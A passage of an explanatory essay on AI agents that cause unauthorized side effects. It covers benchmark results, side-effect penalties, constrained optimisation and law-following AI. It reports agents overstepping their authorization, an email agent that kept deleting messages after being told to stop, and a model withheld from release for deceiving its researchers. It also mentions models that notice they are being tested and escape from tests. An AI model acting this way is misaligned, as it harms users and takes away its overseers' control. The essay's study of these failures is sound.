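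Forgetting doesn't explain why an agent would write down a danger and then confirm the action a moment later. Training may have taught these models to treat the instruction as what matters and the rest of the screen as material for carrying it out. If so, a warning would change the task only if it were in the instruction, and the models would treat any other warning as a comment on the task. That would be a mild version of what Bensinger described. The evidence for this explanation is thin because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may not be what drives its actions.

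Barnett's claim that people can get sound judgements by asking a model is the best supported. With thinking on and all the pages available, the models separated dangerous bookings from safe ones rather well. But this doesn't protect Mei Lin if nobody asks the model for its judgement. Even asking at the last page reduced harmful bookings by only 5 to 12 percentage points, because by then the model had mostly stopped using what it had read earlier. A second model given every page at once would probably catch more harmful bookings.

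The bookings are a poor comparison for the bank theft because none of the agents had anything to gain from the harm. Booking a cooler tub would have completed the job just as well. To avoid the theft, the woman's AI would have to notice the harm and also give up the quickest way to get a million pounds.

### Changes that nobody authorized

Another way to test agents is to write down in advance what the user has allowed and count everything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in a benchmark called SABench, with 201 office tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Let W be the set of changes that the agent makes and A the set of changes that the user has authorized, with a small allowance for routine bookkeeping. The collateral damage is then

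W \ A,

the changes that are in W but not in A. In the gym case, A would contain a reservation in Andrew Bird's name, and the cancellation of a stranger's place would be collateral damage however well it served him.

Many of the tasks make it easy for an agent to do something the user didn't ask for. An agent asked only to reply to a customer's email about an outage may also comment on the linked internal ticket. An agent that moves a meeting may send new invitations to all the attendees from outside the company. In 45 tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to a colleague, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. For these tasks A is empty, so any change the agent makes before asking counts as a violation.

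Eleven models each did all the tasks once. They caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous requests, even though they had been instructed to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous. The overall rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.5%) and GPT-5.4 (7.5%), and highest for DeepSeek V3.2 (23.9%) and Qwen 3.5 Plus (25.9%). In between were MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (13.4%), the model behind the gym and database incidents. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures describe agents from early 2026 better than current ones.

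Completion rates were much closer together. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek caused three times as much collateral damage. A customer who compared only their completion rates would miss this difference.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports that 12.8% of the runs that met the goal caused collateral damage. That figure includes the ambiguous tasks, which have no goal to meet and which the scoring always counts as successes. Among the tasks with a clear request, the figure is 4.1%, or about one successful run in 25. That is still a lot for an assistant that someone uses every day, but it is much less alarming than a flooded house, and in this respect Barnett's prediction about everyday requests looks reasonable.

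Unauthorized changes can be harmless. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar. According to Schneier and Raghavan, Fable opened browsers, wrote a screenshot tool and set up a local web server to collect measurements. He hadn't asked for any of this, but it found the bug. An authorized change can also be seriously wrong. If the woman had told her AI to take the money from the bank's customers, the theft would belong to A, and the collateral damage would be zero.

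### Overstepping without doing harm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, argue that an agent can fail its user without damaging anything. In their example, Emily asks her agent to go through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. She checks and finds that they were only promotions. They argue that the agent still failed her because it made a decision she had kept for herself.

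The sleepless man would have the same complaint if he asked his AI to look into his options and it wrote to the neighbours' landlord. Even if the letter was polite and accurate, he might have preferred to talk to the neighbours first.

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. The software doesn't prevent the agent from overstepping, but the agent can always finish the task without doing so. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. A harness is the ordinary program that gives a model tools and controls how freely it can use them.

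The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. A single model's rate could also vary noticeably with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 19% in the third.

More reasoning didn't help here. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, whereas harmful bookings became much rarer when models could think. This may be because the tasks require different things. An agent has to combine two facts to see the danger to Mei Lin, and reasoning helps with that. Emily had plainly asked for suggestions, so her agent had nothing to work out. Extra effort can also create new opportunities to overstep. When asked to find a sales target in its own workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file.

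Zhang and colleagues wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping caused direct damage to safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. If agents held back because they cared about the damage, they should have overstepped much less in the harmful versions. They overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful in the harmful versions.

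The agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 matched pairs, they did so in 23.5% of runs when the pressure came from everyday circumstances and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. Developers have worked hard on defences against planted instructions, which may explain the difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than those that didn't, but this doesn't show that consulting was the cause.

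The 19.2% rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because the tasks come from cases where an agent had already gone wrong and the researchers added pressures that make overstepping more likely. However, they counted only the violations they had listed for each task, so they would have missed any other kind of overstepping.

### Finished work with harm attached

A user asks a coding agent for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script more than once must not add the same text again. The agent writes a script that merges the files correctly and then empties the file it copied from. A second run has nothing to add, so the script meets the requirement, but it also erases the contents of a file the user never mentioned changing.

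This example comes from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which calls such an outcome a harmful success. It resembles the bank theft on a smaller scale. The agent finishes the job, the user has no error message to investigate, and the damage is in something the request left out.

Four agents attempted 150 programming tasks. On average, they completed 95.1% correctly, but did so without causing the harm in only 37.0%.

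| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These numbers do not mean that coding agents damage something in most of their work, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that cause harm. They began with 200 ordinary programming tasks and had an AI model reword each request slightly, without asking for anything harmful, until a weaker agent did the job but also caused damage. The rewording model had five attempts and could learn from each failure. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the researchers kept the 150 that scored best for quality.

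The search gives a better idea of how fragile ordinary requests are. The two models that did the rewording found a harmful success on the first attempt 16% and 21% of the time. After five attempts, they had found one for 64% and 71% of the combinations of task and agent that they tried. So most requests did not lead to harm after one rewording, even by a model that was trying to cause it, but most had a similar wording that did, which a user in a hurry might type by accident.

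Some of the harms are also open to dispute. People checked a sample of 25 of the chosen tasks and found 21 valid. In the other four, the request might have been unrealistic, the outcome one the user could expect, or the test for harm faulty.

The results reveal little about what the agents knew. An agent that empties a file to prevent duplicates may not have considered that anyone wanted the contents. The results do show that greater ability isn't enough to prevent these mistakes. All four agents were stronger than the ones the researchers used to find the tasks, and they still made the same mistakes more than half the time.

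### A single number for genies

Schneier and Raghavan proposed their "genie coefficient", a measure of how far agents stray from what people meant, before any of these results appeared in print. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures how far a country's income distribution is from perfect equality. They did not give a formula, but they described how to build and score the tests.

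Each task should contain a tempting misreading or shortcut and run in a sealed copy of a real system, where the agent can do damage without hurting anyone. Some tasks should be impossible to do honestly. Testers could also vary the setting of a request so that a reasonable person would act differently in each version. For the sleepless man, the family might be keen to move in one version but not in another, and a good agent would offer to find them a buyer only in the first.

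They want separate scores for misread wishes and for wishes fulfilled by harmful means, based on the agent's worst behaviour and weighted by how much harm each failure would do. Without the weighting, an agent that empties one stranger's bank account in a thousand errands would look ten times safer than an agent that sends ten unwanted calendar invitations in the same number. SABench records whether a change is visible to outsiders but not how bad it is, and AuthorizationBench counts Emily's deleted promotions and a leaked private file as one violation each.

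An agent should not be able to earn a perfect score by stalling, refusing or asking endless questions. The harmless twins in SEAM handle this problem well: they show that GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort avoided nearly all the harm by hardly finishing anything. Schneier and Raghavan would also test the same model in several harnesses to see which restrictions limit its behavior, as Zhang and colleagues did a few months later.

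One reader of the essay pointed out that AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, so they may behave better in the sealed copy than outside it. Another doubted that the copies would stay sealed, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a test that same month and attacked another company. Schneier and Raghavan also hoped the measure would help courts hold users responsible for the plain intent of their requests, but not for what an AI does against that intent. A third reader thought this was too lenient, since anyone who gives a job to a tool they know is unreliable should be responsible for the result.

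A single score would also hide the difference that Loosemore and Bensinger argued about, because an agent that doesn't see the danger to Mei Lin would score the same as one that sees it and books the tub anyway. Testers need to question the agent as well as observe its actions to tell the two apart.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Tests of this kind can affect which models reach the public. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zhou and colleagues tested a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

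OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the *Journal*'s report that during internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive the company's researchers and took actions beyond the scope of its tasks.

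OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, launched weeks earlier, particularly at working without human help. If understanding people better were enough to make a model respect their limits, the more capable successor should have been easier to release, but it was cancelled. Its deception is also hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because a model needs some idea of what its researchers want to know to mislead them about it. But one cancelled model doesn't establish a trend, and nobody can say whether it behaved worse than its predecessor without rates for both on the same tests.

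## Writing the missing conditions down as rules

If an AI might rob a bank to make a woman rich, the obvious remedy is a rule against robbing banks. A designer can write that rule as a penalty on the AI's score or as a side constraint.

### When a penalty is too small

Suppose the AI's score is the money it brings in over a year. Honest work would yield £50,000 and the robbery £1,000,000. If the designer sets the penalty at £400,000, robbery still scores £600,000, so the AI robs the bank. Any penalty below £950,000 fails too. A penalty of £1,000,000 makes honest work the better plan, until the AI finds a bank with £2,000,000. The penalty has to exceed the haul minus £50,000, and the designer has to choose it without knowing how large a haul the AI will find.

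Penalties in training also depend on the trainers detecting the robbery. If they detect only one robbery in ten, a penalty of £1,000,000 lowers the average score of a robbery by £100,000. They would need a penalty above £9,500,000 to deter even the original theft.

A designer could respond by setting an enormous penalty for breaking a rule. *CSPO* (2026), a paper about training AI systems to respect limits, warns that large penalties can make training erratic and the AI overly cautious. For example, an AI that is heavily penalised for anything resembling theft may stop sending invoices.

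The shape of the penalty matters too. Suppose the AI gains one point for each pound it steals, and the penalty is 0.001 times the square of the sum in pounds. The AI then scores highest by stealing £500. If the designer makes the penalty ten times as steep, the AI steals £50. However steep the penalty, the AI still steals something, because the smallest thefts add almost nothing to it. *CSPO* explains that a smooth penalty therefore typically matches a ban only as its size goes to infinity. A flat penalty for any theft avoids this problem, but only if it is larger than anything the AI could gain.

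### Setting a hard limit

The standard mathematical form of a hard limit is the constrained Markov decision process. An agent acts in a series of steps. At each step t it receives a reward r_t, such as money earned, and incurs a cost c_t, such as 1 for a robbery and 0 for anything else. A policy, written π, is the agent's way of choosing actions. The agent has to find the policy that

maximises J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

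subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

E is the average over all possible outcomes, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the most cost the designer will accept. If d is zero, the agent may not choose any policy that could lead to robbery, however much it would gain.

If d is above zero, the limit still allows some robberies. For example, if d is 0.01 and we ignore γ, the agent may rob the bank with a probability of 1%. The highest-scoring policy uses the whole allowance, which raises the woman's average income from £50,000 to £59,500. If many people made the same wish, about one in a hundred would get a stolen £1 million.

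Training programs often turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust its size as they go. They have the agent maximise

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, they update the price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the steps. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below it.

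Suppose the price starts at £400,000, d is zero and η is £100,000. The agent robs the bank six times, as the price rises from £400,000 to £900,000, and stops when it reaches £1,000,000. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns more generally that an agent may break its limits during training if λ is too small, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too high. The six robberies hurt nobody if they happen in a simulation, but the final price is high enough only for the hauls in that simulation, since any haul above £1,050,000 would still be worth stealing.

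*FAITH* (2026) observes that in methods like this, safety and performance compete while the agent is learning. The alternative is to check each action just before it takes effect. A filter that blocks transfers out of other people's accounts would stop a theft of £10 or £10 million. Its weakness is that somebody has to define what to block.

### After robbery, fraud

Suppose a designer's filter works perfectly, and the designer adds a new rule each time the AI finds a harmful plan. The yields below are invented.

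| Newest rule | Best remaining plan | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | Break into the bank's computers and move the money | £1,000,000 |
| Never move money without the account holder's approval | Pose as the bank and trick customers into approving the transfers | £900,000 |
| Never impersonate anyone | Threaten to publish the customers' records unless the bank pays | £700,000 |
| Never make threats | Sell risky investments and disclose the risk on page 40 | £300,000 |
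| Never sell investments | Honest work | £50,000 |

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names this pattern. If a designer penalises the AI's preferred plan, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the AI tried the forbidden plan because it scored well. A close variant is likely to score well for the same reasons, and it may be just as dangerous.

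The rules in the table eventually work. Each one makes crime less profitable, and the last harmful plan may do less damage than the break-in. But the designer has to cover every harmful plan that yields more than £50,000. If there are 20 of them and the designer has a 90% chance of anticipating each one, the chance of anticipating them all is only 12%. At 99% each, it is 82%. Another drawback is that the last rule forbids honest investment advisers as well as dishonest ones.

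A designer can shorten the list by using broader words. "Never deceive anyone for gain" covers the false bank, the misleading investment and many tricks nobody has invented yet. A general penalty on changing the world would go further and name no harms at all. The broadest rule of this kind is the first of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

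Someone has to decide what a broad word covers. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people, but the robot was actually avoiding heat sources. Such a robot would also steer around a radiator, and it might hit someone whose thick coat hid their warmth. "Harm" is harder to detect than a person, since it has to cover stolen savings but not the sales a rival loses to the woman's honest business.

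### Weld and Etzioni's two conditions

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made an early attempt to turn Asimov's law into something a program could check. They imagined a robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They also imagined a software agent that follows an instruction to reduce disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

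They avoided defining harm in general. Instead, the user names particular conditions that the agent must respect, in one of two forms.

The stricter form is "dont-disturb". Let C be a condition, W₀ the world before the agent starts and Wⱼ the world after its jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and for everything that C applies to,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

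For the deleted files, C could be "this file is on the backup tape or still on the disk". The agent may then delete a file from the disk if it is also on the tape, but may not delete the only copy.

The milder form, "restore", lets the agent make C false during the plan as long as C is true again at the end. The agent may leave C false if the user's goal requires that. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's request, and the request above restore. So if an agent can free disk space only by destroying valuable files, it should refuse the job.

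The agent checks these conditions while it builds its plan. When it considers an action that would break a dont-disturb condition, it looks for a way to make the action safe, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. If it finds none, it drops the action and searches for another. Weld and Etzioni preferred this to scoring every outcome, because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan. Their agent accepts any plan that meets the goal and the conditions.

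A dont-disturb condition never requires the agent to make anything true. If a private file is already open to everyone, the agent needn't restrict access to it. An agent that changes nothing therefore satisfies every such condition, so no set of them can conflict. Asimov's clause about inaction has no such guarantee. Weld and Etzioni considered having agents prevent harm by other people, but worried that an agent might neglect useful work to keep looking for danger. They also expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

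The method works only if the agent knows everything relevant about the world, every action has a predictable effect, and nobody else changes anything. On the sleepless man's street, other people do change things. His AI could send forged complaints that lead the landlord to evict the family. A rule that covers only the AI's own actions would let it harm the family this way, because the landlord carries out the eviction.

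Weld and Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that this hasn't happened. Weld and Etzioni's disk-space example proved more accurate, since an agent did much the same to PocketOS's database thirty-two years later.

### Rules for an agent that cannot be certain

A real agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will do. If its rule forbids any risk of taking money from someone who doesn't owe it, the agent can't send an invoice, because the invoice might contain a mistake. Almost every action carries some small risk of serious harm, so a ban on any risk forbids nearly everything. Banning only actions that are certain to cause harm is no better, because harm is almost never certain and the ban would rarely apply.

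The natural compromise is a threshold, such as forbidding any action with more than a one in 1,000 chance of charging the wrong person. If each of the woman's invoices has a one in 2,000 chance, the rule permits all of them. But if her AI sends 10,000, it will wrongly charge five people on average, and there is over a 99% chance that it will wrongly charge at least one.

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in ethics. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The skier may or may not be doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. Suppose a moral rule permits shooting only if we are at least 95% sure that the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose also that a second skier threatens another ten people, and that we are 96% sure about each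 skier. The rule permits each shot on its own. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that both skiers are acting on purpose is only about 92%, so the rule seems to forbid the two shots together.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that such rules protect individuals, not groups, so we should consider the chance that each skier is innocent, not the chance that at least one of them is. This removes the contradiction. It also suits the invoices fairly well, since each customer faces only a tiny risk of a mistake, which the woman can refund. But if her AI bills the same customer every day, that customer's risk adds up.

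*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes another reply, which is to ignore chances below a certain size. This may be good enough for a person making a few risky choices in a lifetime, but not for a company whose agents run millions of errands a month.

The constrained Markov decision process deals with accumulation by limiting the total. A designer who accepts five wrongful charges a year can set the limit, d, at five. But the formula counts a deliberate theft and an honest mistake equally, so a very accurate agent could use its allowance on five thefts. To prevent this, the designer needs a limit on accidents and an outright ban on any theft the agent expects to succeed.

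### Using the law as the list

The law already contains long lists of forbidden acts, with general terms to cover new cases and courts to settle what the terms mean. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents should serve the people they work for only within the law. They treat the law as a side constraint, the kind of limit that the philosopher Robert Nozick defended in ethics. They call an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman", and worry most that governments might use henchmen to carry out unlawful orders.

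A law-following agent would refuse to rob the bank, blackmail it, trick its customers or forge complaints about the neighbours. Agents will not necessarily refuse by default. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will do what a law-abiding user intends, and an AI that does exactly what its user intends will break the law for a user who wants it to.

Since an AI is not a legal person, the law currently places no duties on it. O'Keefe and colleagues would change this by giving agents duties without the rights of a person. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler option of designing an agent to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place. The paper finds some support for this in recent California and New York laws, which refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

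A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, asked why designers should encode laws rather than simply what people want, since an AI that understood what people want would already obey every law that was obviously a good idea. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that people disagree about values, and that a few companies shouldn't settle those disagreements for everyone. In early 2024, Google's Gemini angered many users by producing racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. In a republic, the law has at least passed through elected legislatures and independent courts.

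The law permits many cruel acts. The sleepless man's AI could report the family to the council for every trivial breach of the rules, or help him buy their house and refuse to renew their lease as soon as the law allowed. In the vending machine simulation, a law-following model would probably have refused to fix prices, but it could still have sent a rival to expensive suppliers. Kolt and colleagues accept this and describe following the law as necessary for a safe AI but not sufficient.

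The law can also be too strict. A driver may reasonably break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital, and an agent that enforced unjust laws perfectly could be worse than officials who sometimes looked away. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want agents to follow every law, since murder matters far more than jaywalking, and they expect even a law-following agent to break some laws occasionally. They leave open which laws an agent should follow and how often it may break them. Someone therefore has to choose the laws and decide on the exceptions, which is some of the work that relying on the law was supposed to save.

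Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that law-following AI faces a dilemma. If an agent follows the letter of the law, it will look for the nearest unblocked strategy, as a company does when it finds a tax loophole. If it follows the spirit, it has to work out what each law is for, which requires the same contested value judgements that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

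The second half of the dilemma is overstated. Working out why the law forbids fraud is a much smaller task than working out everything people value, and judges have centuries of precedents and methods for doing it. Kolt and colleagues suggest teaching agents these methods, including the rule against absurd readings of a statute. The first half is more serious. An agent could decide whether a plan is legal by predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the agent must then ignore its own power to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or arrange a pardon. Otherwise, the bank robbery could pass the test because the agent could corrupt the trial.

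Hernandez Delgado also objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why it should be easier to make an AI care about laws than about values. An agent might obey the law in tests and break it when nobody is watching. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that present training methods can't guarantee obedience, so their best case is about which rules to choose. The agents in the SEAM experiments booked appointments that they had recognised as dangerous, and nothing suggests they would have paid more attention to a law.

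### Rules that developers write

AI companies already give their models written rules. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that relies mainly on the model's judgement. The company wants Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, who doesn't harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. The constitution also includes a short list of hard constraints that Claude may not weigh against anything else, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

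These hard constraints closely resemble dont-disturb conditions. They limit only Claude's own actions, so Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Anthropic intends them for flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be crossing the line or thinks it quite likely. Claude uses judgement for smaller risks.

Removing a stranger from a gym waiting list is far too minor to violate any hard constraint, so only judgement could have prevented it. Anthropic released the model behind that agent the month after it published the constitution. A longer list of constraints might have banned queue-jumping, but it would then have needed an exception for the patient with a suspected heart attack.

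OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company forbids its models to take illegal actions and tells them to limit side effects and inform the user about them. In one of its examples of a misunderstood task, a user asks the assistant to clean up their desktop and the assistant deletes all their files.

Both companies publish these documents, so outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended. Kolt and colleagues object that companies often choose such rules with little public input. Customers have some say because they can take their business elsewhere, but the family next door can't, since they didn't choose the sleepless man's AI.

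### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, gave an agent a short, clear rule. She was using OpenClaw, the software from the gym case, to tidy her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete in another inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

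The agent began deleting emails. Yue told it to stop, then told it again in different words, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut it down there.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Her real one was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long job fills that space, OpenClaw replaces the earlier text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, the summary left out the instruction to wait, so the agent still had its main task but not the condition attached to it.

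Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored two new orders to stop. The reports disagree about the damage. Tom's Hardware says the agent wiped the inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete emails.

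Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The problem was that she gave the rule as an ordinary message in the conversation, so it was part of the text that the software was free to shorten. Better wording would hardly have helped, because the rule already named the forbidden action and had no loophole.

Afterwards, the agent promised to save the rule in a permanent file that compaction leaves alone. This would keep the rule in the model's context, but the model could still disobey it. Yue would have been safer with an agent that had permission to read her email but not to delete it. It could still have suggested which emails to delete, and she could have deleted them herself after reading the suggestions.

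## Penalising side effects in general

An impact penalty takes points off the AI's score for changing the world more than its task requires, whatever the change is. Nobody has to think of each side effect in advance, as they would to write a rule against robbery.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns points only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can deduct points for breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. They suggested penalising the robot for change in general, or limiting the total amount of change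 it could make.

### What to compare the world with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split any such penalty into two parts. The baseline is the state of the world that the designer uses for comparison, and the deviation measure gives the distance between that state and the actual one. At each step, the AI's total score is

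r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and β sets how heavily change counts.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, but other people change the world too. Krakovna and colleagues built a tiny simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The AI only has to walk to a goal square, and the sushi isn't in its way. But once the sushi is eaten, it can't be restored, so an AI penalised for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference. On the sleepless man's street, such an AI might sabotage the family's house sale, even if they had been longing to move for a year.

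A designer can instead use as the baseline the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the AI gets no penalty for it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the AI lifts it off. The AI earns its reward for rescuing the vase. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so the AI also gets a penalty for as long as the vase is whole. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, and many of the agents with this baseline did so in the experiments. Similarly, an AI rewarded for stopping a fraudulent withdrawal could collect the reward and then let the thief have the money.

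Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI is penalised at most once for rescuing the vase, because the intact vase is then part of the baseline. Comparing only the immediate results misses delayed harm. If the AI puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at that moment, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the AI did nothing more. The designer therefore has to simulate the results of acting and of doing nothing some way into the future before comparing them.

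Even that can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The AI is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing more, so it gains nothing by going back to close the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the AI never acted. That gives it a reason to close the door, but it can also give it a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. No baseline by itself distinguishes the effects an AI should undo from those it should leave alone.

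Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that an AI driving a car might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues add that inaction on a winding road always leads to a crash, so an AI whose side effects are measured against inaction could spill coffee all over the car without being penalised.

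### How to measure the change

Counting the differences between two states is hard because the count depends on how the designer describes them. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. They also considered penalising empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment from records of an agent's actions in text, as a measure of its influence.

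A designer could penalise the AI if it can no longer return to the baseline. This treats all irreversible changes alike. Breaking eggs for an omelette is irreversible, so an AI that does it incurs the full penalty and can then set the kitchen on fire without further penalty.

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, does distinguish these. Let R(x; y) be how easily the AI can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the AI is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it shrinks with each step of the journey. Then

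d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over every state x in the set S of possible states. In words, the AI pays for the average amount by which it has made states harder for itself to reach. Breaking one vase puts some states out of reach, and breaking a hundred puts many more out of reach.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the AI could expect to score on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty and the AI's total score are

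Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight on the penalty, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The vertical bars mean that the AI pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an AI that hid from people who were about to switch it off would keep abilities it would otherwise lose, and a charge for losses alone would leave that free.

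The *future-tasks method*, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, gives a bonus instead of a charge. The AI acts as though it will get another, unknown job in the same place once this one is over. A broken vase is bad because the next job might be to put flowers in it. The bonus in state s is

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

F(i) is the chance that the next job is job i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the AI would need to finish it. The discount γ is a number below 1, so a job that takes longer is worth less. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. To prevent interference, the researchers replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s′ is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing. The AI then gains nothing by saving the sushi for a future job, because the sushi would have been gone anyway. When every action has a predictable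 effect, this change gives the AI the same incentives as relative reachability.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out what such methods are for. They imagine a designer who has not yet told the AI the true goal, but has a chance p of revealing it at each step. Until then, the best the AI can do is to maximise, over time,

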